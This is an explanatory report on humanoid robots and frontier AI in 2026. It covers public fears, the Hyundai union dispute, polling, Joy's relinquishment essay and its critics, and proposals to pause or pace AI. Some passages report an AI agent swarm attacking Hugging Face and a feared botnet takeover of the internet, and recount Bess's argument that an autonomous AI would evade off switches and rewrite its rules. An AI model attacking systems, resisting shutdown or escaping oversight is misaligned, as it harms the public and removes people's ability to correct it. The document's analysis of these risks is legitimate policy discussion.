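# Should fears about capable machines slow AI progress, or lead to safeguards that keep robots cooperating with people?

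## What people fear from capable machines, and the two answers

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. In 2026 several carmakers were training them for factory work, with AI models controlling their movements. Some people want to stop or slow the development of such machines, while others want it to continue under rules and design measures that keep the machines cooperating with people.

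The first answer is to slow progress, through either a pause or pacing. A pause stops a defined activity, such as training an AI model or putting a robot to work, for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow without stopping their growth. The second answer is to use safeguards, which are legal, operational or design measures that lower the chance or severity of harm while the machine stays in use. Examples include a speed limit for a robot near people and a law that requires a test before sale.

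Both answers concern machine maturity, the stage at which a machine acts competently over long tasks without step-by-step human direction. To reach it, a robot needs a body with enough strength, balance and dexterity, and an AI model that can work out what to do with that body. Different firms often build the two. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced that Boston Dynamics would combine its robots with AI models from Google DeepMind, according to Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor partners with Google on AI-based humanoid robotics tech* (2026). Bodies and models advance at different speeds and raise different fears. A strong robot with a poor model endangers anyone standing near it, while a very capable model can do harm through computers alone.

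### What the machines can do in late 2026

Atlas, the humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics unveiled in January 2026, is physically capable of much more than its current work requires. Hyundai claims that it lifts up to 50 kilograms, has 56 degrees of freedom (independent directions of joint movement) and learns new work in under a day, according to Gamereactor's *Hyundai avslører omfattende plan for robotteknologi*, a Norwegian summary of a company press release. At the training centre that Hyundai opened in Georgia in September, the robots practise preparing materials and sorting car parts into assembly order. Boston Dynamics aims to have them assembling parts by 2030, as Lee reported in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026). Tests in chip factories should begin in 2027 with GlobalFoundries, according to 권 (2026), in *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장*.

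Figure 02, a humanoid from the American firm Figure AI, spent eleven months at a BMW plant, where it worked 1,250 hours and handled 90,000 parts, according to *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant* (Chea, 2026). That is one part every 50 seconds, which is useful but narrow work. Chea also reported that the robot worked ten hours every weekday, but 1,250 hours is only about 125 such days, so it cannot have kept that schedule for all eleven months. Agility, an Oregon company, has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in the summer of 2026. These robots are not mature in the sense above, because they do short, repetitive tasks in places that people have prepared for them.

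Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is further along in work that doesn't require a body. *Robots in the City* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how safe Seoul streets look with robots in them, used two such models as research assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned three street photographs into 18 images by removing people and vehicles, changing day to midnight and adding robots. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then sorted 17,998 short written explanations by topic, and a human annotator separately coded 150 of them as a check. Two smaller models did less well when given 500 invented personas and asked to judge the streets as those people would. Real people picked a street with a humanoid as safer than one with a small delivery robot in 24% of trials, while the models, playing people of the same age and gender, did so in 4% and 7%.

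### Four kinds of fear

The fears fall into four kinds: physical injury, lost work, emotional dependence and loss of human control.

Of these fears, only physical injury concerns machines already in use. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and Mint mentions one that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. Their engineers worry most about power failure. When a two-legged robot loses power, it stops moving and loses its balance, and, as the safety engineer Michele Silva put it, "it can fall over and crush you".

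One fear is emotional dependence, that people will come to rely on machines for company. For now this fear is about chatbots, and there is little data on it. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey that Quinnipiac University Poll published in March, found that 5% of Americans had used AI for companionship, but this figure doesn't measure how many of them depend on it. The question would become more pressing with humanoid robots in the home, which some makers plan to sell.

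Loss of human control means people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. On 21 March 2026, protesters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and then marched to xAI's office to call for a pause in AI development. The fear of losing control is much more about the AI model than the robot, so a ban on humanoids would do little to address it. The worst scenarios involve systems more capable than today's.

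### Lost work: the dispute at Hyundai

Fear of job losses has led to open conflict at Hyundai Motor. In January 2026, weeks after the unveiling of Atlas, the company's branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union declared in a newsletter that "not a single Atlas robot will be permitted onto the factory floor". Chea reported that the union called the robots a convenient excuse for a profit-seeking company not to hire people. The union also rejected any introduction of the robots without its consent. By June it was instead asking for guaranteed employment after the robots arrive, and *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) described a possible strike as a way to press this demand.

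Accounts differ on how much the Hyundai strikes had to do with robots. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, presented the partial strike of 15 July as the union's first against humanoids. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, reported Hyundai's reply that the union's demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would appear only in the United States, in 2028. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, named robotics as a key issue that delayed the settlement. Both sides were probably bargaining over all of these issues at once.

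The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August, four days after the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources estimated that the year's lost production was 55,200 vehicles and lost sales were more than 2.3 trillion won (roughly $1.7 billion), according to Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai estimated lost sales at more than 1 trillion won. Nobody can say how much of either estimate is due to Atlas. On 31 August, 78.6% of the union's 39,638 members voted, and 61.5% of those voters approved the agreement. Its terms include a promise to hire 500 technical workers by 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*.

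The union got much less on robots than it had demanded in January. Hyundai agreed to share information on new projects and, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026), to hold further talks on employment when new businesses start. None of the reported terms bars Atlas. Three weeks later Hyundai opened the Georgia training centre and repeated its plan to place about 25,000 of the robots on Hyundai and Kia lines around the world. The union has time, mostly because Hyundai's schedule is slow. The group expects to introduce humanoids at its future factories only from 2032, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor steps up physical AI push amid Chinese competition, stock slump* (2026).

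### What surveys measure

Polls about AI mostly don't measure attitudes toward robots. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction (*Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI*, 2026). Views were calmer in a survey that did ask about robots, by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov. It found that Americans expect robots to start taking jobs within five years, but not their own. Most would accept robots in stock rooms and loading docks, and 39% would be comfortable with them at a self-checkout (Capelouto, *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs*, 2026).

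Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans feared that AI could make them or someone they live with lose a job, and 37% did not. In polling by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

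The most neutral wording on slowing down comes from Pew Research Center, which asked 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February about the speed at which AI is advancing. In *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Pew reports that 63% said too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly, and 16% were not sure. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

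People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. In summer 2025, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,509 US adults about a pause. The question first told them that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% supported the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. The mention of experts lends the idea some authority, and the question lists no drawbacks, so 67% is best read as an upper figure.

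The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported similar support in 2025. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Because the shares total 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have endorsed both. Those answers are compatible, but the overlap means that the 64% does not measure how many people would rather stop AI than regulate it. Polls by organizations that don't campaign on AI also find support for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adult citizens, found that 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

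Americans can seem content with AI when a poll asks a different question. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that the pollster HarrisX interviewed 2,011 registered voters in July 2026, and 56% had a favourable view of AI while 36% had an unfavourable one. Voters can like AI and still think it is coming too fast.

Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how much news coverage changes people's attitudes to robots that work beside them. They gave 1,151 people, representative of the German working population in age and gender, one of six invented newspaper articles about such robots. Three articles were favourable and three unfavourable, and each dealt with jobs, workers' autonomy or safety. Participants then rated statements about the robots from 1 (no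 agreement) to 7 (full agreement). Agreement that interaction with them carries significant risks averaged 3.37 after an unfavourable article and 3.01 after a favourable one. Agreement that they are a positive addition to many workplaces averaged 4.47 after an unfavourable article and 4.64 after a favourable one.

These shifts are small, the larger about a quarter of a standard deviation, and both groups leaned the same way on both statements. The articles also differed in content as well as tone. One forecast 30% fewer severe injuries and the other 30% more, so readers who changed their minds may simply have believed what they read. The preprint also claims that bad news changes how people weigh risk against benefit, with high perceived risk cancelling part of the benefit. But its regression tables list the main effect of risk once as −0.687 and once as +0.687, while the interaction term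 stays at −0.324, and the direction of the finding depends on which sign is right.

The robot's shape also seems to matter. In a study by Jang and colleagues, 25 unpaid human volunteers looked at generated pictures of streets. They judged a street with a delivery robot safer than the same street without one in 59% of trials, but a street with a humanoid safer in only 28%. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the pictures were generated, but the gap is wide enough to justify a larger test.

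Experts and the public worry about different things. Safety engineers first bring up falling robots, which none of these polls asked about. They also tend to see the problem as solvable, with emergency stops, sensors in the robot and in the room around it, and a chip that halts the machine when a person comes too close. Brad Porter, who heads the robot maker Cobot, told the Wall Street Journal that people should keep the risks in perspective, since his wheeled machines move at walking speed and have no crushing grip. On jobs, Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics told Chea that Korean unions should come to see automation as support for their members. Most of these people sell robots or speak for those who do, and they are individuals rather than a sample, so their views can't be expressed as a percentage to compare with Pew's 63%. Experts also don't all agree, since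 some proposed the pause that Verasight asked about.

### The case for slowing and the case for going on

The case for slowing AI progress is that machines can do more than anyone can guarantee they will do safely. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization expects to publish a standard by mid-2028 on humanoids that lose their stability. Hyundai wants the capacity to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028 and plans to put the first ones to work that same year. If the panel runs late, the robots could be at work before the standard is published. Testing has also become harder. A conventional welding robot follows fixed rules and gives a constant result, whereas an AI-directed humanoid works on statistical likelihoods, so a good result today is weaker evidence of how it will perform tomorrow. With frontier AI, people could also lose the ability to correct a system,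 and then they could not add a missing safeguard afterwards. Waiting means giving up some years of benefit, but someone who sees even a modest probability of a loss that nobody can undo has a reason to wait.

Those who oppose slowing down reply that delay also harms people. Wei Ding, who runs the robot maker Noble Machines, points to jobs close to toxic chemicals or inches from heavy machinery, which people will keep doing until robots can. Makers also learn how robots fail by running them, and a pause on all use would stop that learning. And if a careful firm stops while its rivals continue, the machines will arrive anyway, and the firm will have less say in how they work. Chea argued in January that Hyundai's union could hold the company back while Tesla, which has no company-wide union, tried out its own humanoid in Texas.

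The argument from rivals has since weakened, at least for humanoids. Hyundai's shares fell from a record close of 755,000 won in June to 312,000 in October, partly because car earnings were poor and partly because investors doubted that robots would make money soon. Boston Dynamics lost 626.6 billion won in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of 136 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026). Those figures give little sign that a firm would lose a market by spending another year on safety. Chea's evidence that unions elsewhere raise no obstacle is also weaker than it looks, because her main example of a European company with strong unions is BMW, and the plant she cites is in South Carolina.

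The two answers conflict only in their strictest forms. A developer can combine them by going ahead to a stated point and stopping there until someone shows that a safeguard works. Verasight's question described a similar pause, which would end once regulation was in place. Agility's robots likewise work on a factory floor, but for now in a cage that separates them from people. Hyundai plans to start Atlas on sorting and carrying parts and to move it to complex assembly only after validation.

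Much then depends on the condition for ending a pause and on who judges whether it has been met. If machines must be "proven safe" but no test is stated, no machine may ever meet the condition, and the pause would amount to a ban. A condition that the developer sets and checks itself may not delay anything. Hyundai's plan, as reported, includes no outside judge.

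## The call in 2000 to give up dangerous research, and the replies

Relinquishment means permanently giving up a line of research because people judge its results too dangerous, whereas a pause is meant to end. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called for relinquishment in parts of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Joy was chief scientist and co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and he published the essay in Wired, a magazine better known for promoting new technology.

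### The argument for relinquishment

The argument starts from self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot or an engineered microbe that can copy itself may become many. Joy was familiar with runaway copying on computer networks, where at worst it disabled machines or took down a network, but he expected organisms and robots to do physical damage. His concern about robots depended on a forecast that by 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to him enough for an intelligent robot. From there he saw only a small step to robots that build improved copies of themselves.

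His second premise is that small groups could use these technologies. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large programmes. The new technologies would require none of these, so one person with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction.

The third premise is that some mistakes would be irreversible. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had described artificial "bacteria" tough enough to spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. Joy pointed out that a simple laboratory accident could release something like this. The knowledge behind it would be just as hard to take back, since people can copy ideas freely. He also thought the breakthrough to self-replication could come suddenly, without a large final project to alert people.

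He considered two other ways to avoid the danger and rejected both. People could leave Earth, but their problems might follow them, and most people would stay behind. They could build defences, such as Drexler's proposed immune system of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but these machines might also attack living things. The remaining option was to limit development "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

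The first premise has held up only in part. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular machines that could build almost anything was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has made it. The humanoids now working in car plants don't build copies of themselves either. Software copying, which worried him least, is harder to dismiss in 2026, because a frontier AI model is a set of files, and anyone who holds them can run as many copies as they have computers for.

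### What to stop, and how to check

Joy never listed the research he wanted stopped. He wrote that people would have to agree on where they wanted to go before they could work out what to relinquish. He did not want to end all genetic engineering. He thought golden rice, engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably good if developed with care. In that field, he worried that someone would make a plague.

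Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them arms its enemies. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. This precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the 1972 treaty has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons for years after signing it.

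Joy recognized that checking would be difficult, and more so the more closely forbidden work resembled permitted work. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case, because inspectors could tell military from civilian uses reasonably well and instruments could detect radioactivity. Robotics and genetics have no such dividing line, and companies do most of the work. Inspectors would therefore need unprecedented access to firms, including their computer systems, and the firms would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the doctors' Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal risk. Joy admitted that all this would reduce privacy and commercial freedom, and he expected strong resistance. He did not estimate what the world would lose in medicines or other benefits.

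### How much to give up

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts of very rapid progress, had alarmed Joy and was also one of his critics. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil accepted the dangers and wrote that he often defended Joy against people who called the dangers impossible, but he objected to giving up whole fields. Joy had not spelled out so broad a demand, though he was vague enough to be read that way.

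Kurzweil argued that nobody could stop nanotechnology as a field, because it results from countless projects, across many industries and with different aims, that are making parts smaller. He said a ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. It would also mean telling cancer patients that researchers had cancelled their treatments because somebody might one day misuse the same techniques.

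Kurzweil proposed a much narrower relinquishment, in which engineers would agree never to build machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Drexler's Foresight Institute had already drafted this rule. Kurzweil also favoured a ban on replicating machines that carry their own instructions for replication. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine has to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, so whoever controls the server can stop the copying. Kurzweil wanted these rules to be accompanied by regulators, police surveillance and defensive technology made for each threat.

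This directly answers the premise about self-replication, and does so well for engineers who mean well. It answers the worry about small groups less well, since a person who wants to do harm can leave the server out of the design. Against such people Kurzweil relied on defences, with the computer virus as his test case. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated, without giving a source, that antivirus measures had kept the damage to much less than a tenth of 1% of the networks' benefit. He conceded that computer viruses don't kill, but replied that people would respond far more intensely to something that did.

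But antivirus makers learn from past attacks. If the first escape of a replicating machine could be the last, as Joy feared, an intense response afterwards might come too late. Kurzweil also did not answer the objection that defensive machines could be as dangerous as the ones they were meant to stop.

### Whether society can brake in time

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2000) objected to Joy's way of forecasting the future in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. Brown directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They accused Joy of tunnel vision, by which they meant predicting a technology's path while leaving out the governments, courts, protesters and customers who would slow or redirect it.

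Their main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected a small reactor in every home. A longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), added that as late as 1974 experts had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Genetically modified food met similar resistance. Farmers uprooted crops, and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing an engineered corn called StarLink, then faced hundreds of millions in costs when the corn turned up where it shouldn't have.

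In the longer reply, Brown and Duguid also argued that an organism or machine needs a suitable environment to copy itself, and that people can change that environment, as they did when they introduced sanitation and public health codes. The first artificial replicators would be fragile and depend on specialised surroundings that their makers control. This is probably the best reply anyone made to the first premise, at least for physical machines. It is weaker for software, whose environment is any computer that can run it.

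Brown and Duguid had less of an answer on small groups. They thought laboratories watch one another closely enough to prevent most leaks and trace the rest. A person working alone escapes that scrutiny, and they conceded in a note that such people can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy disputed that last point, which Brown and Duguid asserted more than they argued for.

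Their view of robots has dated badly. In both replies they said that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a 2000 meeting on humanoids at MIT, where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. Hyundai's claim that Atlas learns new work in under a day may be exaggerated, but machines can now learn, so their supposed inability to do so is no longer a reason for calm.

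The case for social brakes doesn't depend on that idea, but irreversible mistakes are a problem for it. The people who helped slow nuclear technology included neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, who became worried after the accidents there. Opposition that follows an accident works as a brake when the first accident is survivable. Brown and Duguid answered that the step from serious harm to the end of humanity is far larger than forecasters assume, and that exaggerating threats also does harm. They pointed to Thomas Malthus, whose prediction that population would outrun food helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain.

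They were also unfair to Joy in presenting his remedy as scientists of good conscience refusing dangerous work, when he had also asked for treaties and inspection. Some of the checks they admired were themselves ways of slowing down. Monsanto's suspension was a pause, even though its customers and critics forced it.

### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

Joy did not mention the best-known case of scientists stopping their own research, which involved recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms). Brown and Duguid brought it up in their reply to Joy, when they praised the Foresight Institute for following the example of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules on recombinant DNA. Kurzweil borrowed his narrow form of relinquishment from the same institute.

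In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, mainly those that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The rest of biology carried on during the pause, which lasted about seven months, until scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009) recounts that the meeting led to guidelines that let the experiments continue. The NIH's version, issued in 1976, required stronger containment for riskier work, using both sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, and still forbade a few experiments.

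Biologists paused a short list of experiments for some months, and the pause led to rules. Nobody can say whether it prevented an accident, because nobody knows how dangerous the postponed experiments would have been.

Commercial AI lacks most of the conditions that kept that pause short. The biologists could name the experiments they feared. Most of them worked on public grants, so a single agency could write rules and withhold money from laboratories that broke them. AI companies pay for their own research and sell the results, which is the difficulty Joy foresaw with commercial technologies. The biologists could also contain their work by using weakened bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

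### AI researchers consider their own field

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members including the two chairs, almost all of them prominent AI researchers, such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. The panel's task included weighing fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines and considering whether research guidelines would be useful.

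The members worked in three groups, on the pace and control of AI, on shorter-term problems, and on ethics and law. After months of email and telephone discussion, they met privately for two days in February 2009. They chose Asilomar partly to recall the biologists' 1975 meeting there. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the situations were otherwise different, because the biologists had faced a sudden advance and were in the middle of a moratorium, while AI had progressed gradually, and even disappointingly to many in the field.

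The panel doubted that machines would design ever more intelligent machines in a runaway process, or that there would be any large-scale loss of control. The chairs reported no vote or probability estimate. They called for research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. They also wanted machines that explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly, and early work against criminals who might use AI in computer viruses. The ethics group discussed legal liability and machines that simulate feelings. The second concern looks more pressing now that people use chatbots for company.

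Horvitz and Selman proposed no limits on research. The closest thing to one is a remark in The New York Times that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory. They also wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely before they had the evidence for this. By their own report, some members wanted more research to establish how likely those outcomes were.

Selman, one of the panel's chairs, later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found outside warnings too alarmist. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. But in AAAI's 2025 study of the field, 70% of the researchers surveyed opposed halting research until safety mechanisms are in place, according to The Decoder's *Most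 AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, though 82% thought that if private companies develop artificial general intelligence, it should be under public control.

### Waiting for certainty

The historian Michael Bess argued for stopping in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI* (2015 or later), but his argument depends much less on small groups or self-replication. He imagined a robot with human-like intelligence and motives that tries to improve itself, as people do through exercise or study. Each redesign makes it better at the next, until within weeks its makers no longer understand or control it.

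Bess then argued that built-in safeguards can't solve the problem. People can keep firm control of a machine that lacks real autonomy, but its usefulness is limited. If a machine had real autonomy, it would find ways around an off switch, rewrite the moral code its makers gave it and reinterpret any rules. People would learn whether it was friendly only after making it, when it might be too late. He therefore invoked the precautionary principle, under which people hold back from an action that might do grave harm until they know it is safe.

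The weak point in Bess's argument is the choice between full autonomy and firm control. People give employees a lot of independence and can still overrule or dismiss them, so the two can coexist at least to some degree. Bess also assumed that an intelligent machine would want to escape control, but in his example its designers had given it that motive. Machine maturity does not require that motive. His argument would not rule out a humanoid that sorts car parts.

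Bess's proposal would defer the machines it covers until people are "completely certain" that those machines would do no harm. No test can provide that certainty, so an indefinite deferral on these terms would amount to relinquishment. Later proposals have required less. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence would lift the ban once there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

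## Proposals from 2023 to 2026 to pause or pace frontier AI

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). The signatories wanted the laboratories to stop voluntarily and use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would check. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. No leading laboratory stopped, and no government intervened. The signatories also set no condition for resuming training beyond the six-month minimum.

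In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the letter, called for a much stronger measure: a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Companies could still train less capable models. But the institute didn't say who would enforce the ban or decide when scientists agreed, and a developer can't always tell beforehand whether a training run will produce superintelligence.

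### From stopping to pacing

In 2026 people inside the industry began asking for ways to slow down. In June Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI development. Scientific American reported that the company offered missile treaties as a loose model. Any pause would have to include the leading laboratories, which would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine.

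In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The proposal would not stop any research immediately. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* quotes the statement as saying that society may need "the option to buy time", but the signatories did not specify who would use that option or when.

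The request was easy to sign because it was modest. Danny Sawyer of Google commented that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that having a plan was better than panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Fist and Khan noted that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Two developments had convinced him. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. He thought it had sped up progress drastically since the summer. The other was an attack in July by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable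 swarm, no better aligned with what people want, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed that every frontier company accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had.

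Amodei also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is fair for research but weaker for law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had complained in June that Congress can take several years to act, and lawmakers could have used an early pause to set up the testing he now wants.

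### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. The law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Under the first principle, a company would assess a frontier model's risks when it started training the model, when it started using it internally and before release. It would also report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test the models for biological and cybersecurity dangers, threats to national security and loss of control. If they found an unacceptable risk, regulators could block the model's release, training or internal use. In June Amodei had asked only for the power to block deployment. Covering training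 and internal use matters because a company can use a model to build its successor long before it sells either.

Amodei would also make embedded evaluators compulsory, on the pattern of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a company trains a much more capable model, it would wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt. According to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compared the limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

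Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year to help build their successors, and a 60-day wait about six. That would prevent a runaway in which each generation takes days, but it would still allow progress much faster than today's. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported a similar objection from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". During the wait, a company could also keep doing research with its previous model, so it would lose only the advantage of the newer one. And if the rule covers only large jumps in capability, companies have a reason to advance in small steps.

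Under the last principle, an agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond one of them unless its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power. He suggested that a body such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could set the thresholds, but he gave no values for them.

A block under this principle would end once the safety measures caught up, which assumes that somebody can tell when they have. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied on the same day that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model might pose later. Regulators could then approve dangerous models. This is the most serious objection to case-by-case rules, and the power to block a model doesn't answer it, because a regulator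 who can't recognize the danger won't use that power.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a much shorter text by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

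The test for the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki had suggested a more specific milestone, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

The two companies disagree about when building a more capable model is justified. Amodei would allow it as long as the company's safety measures kept up. Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that fully shares human aims, if it were far beyond their understanding. In their view, evidence that a model behaves well would not be enough to justify building it. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control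 over its future, and they called on other laboratories to make the same commitment.

Amodei is much clearer than OpenAI about enforcement. He wants public agencies or licensed testers, along with legal powers, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. OpenAI's plan relies on standards that laboratories agree on among themselves. As Diario TI pointed out, Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. They mentioned OpenAI's own costly pause in September and complained that the company now makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. An agreement wouldn't solve that problem unless someone verified compliance.

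### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to define its thresholds partly by perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly, on average, a language model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it did not see in training.

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. This means the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose each time among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, that is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

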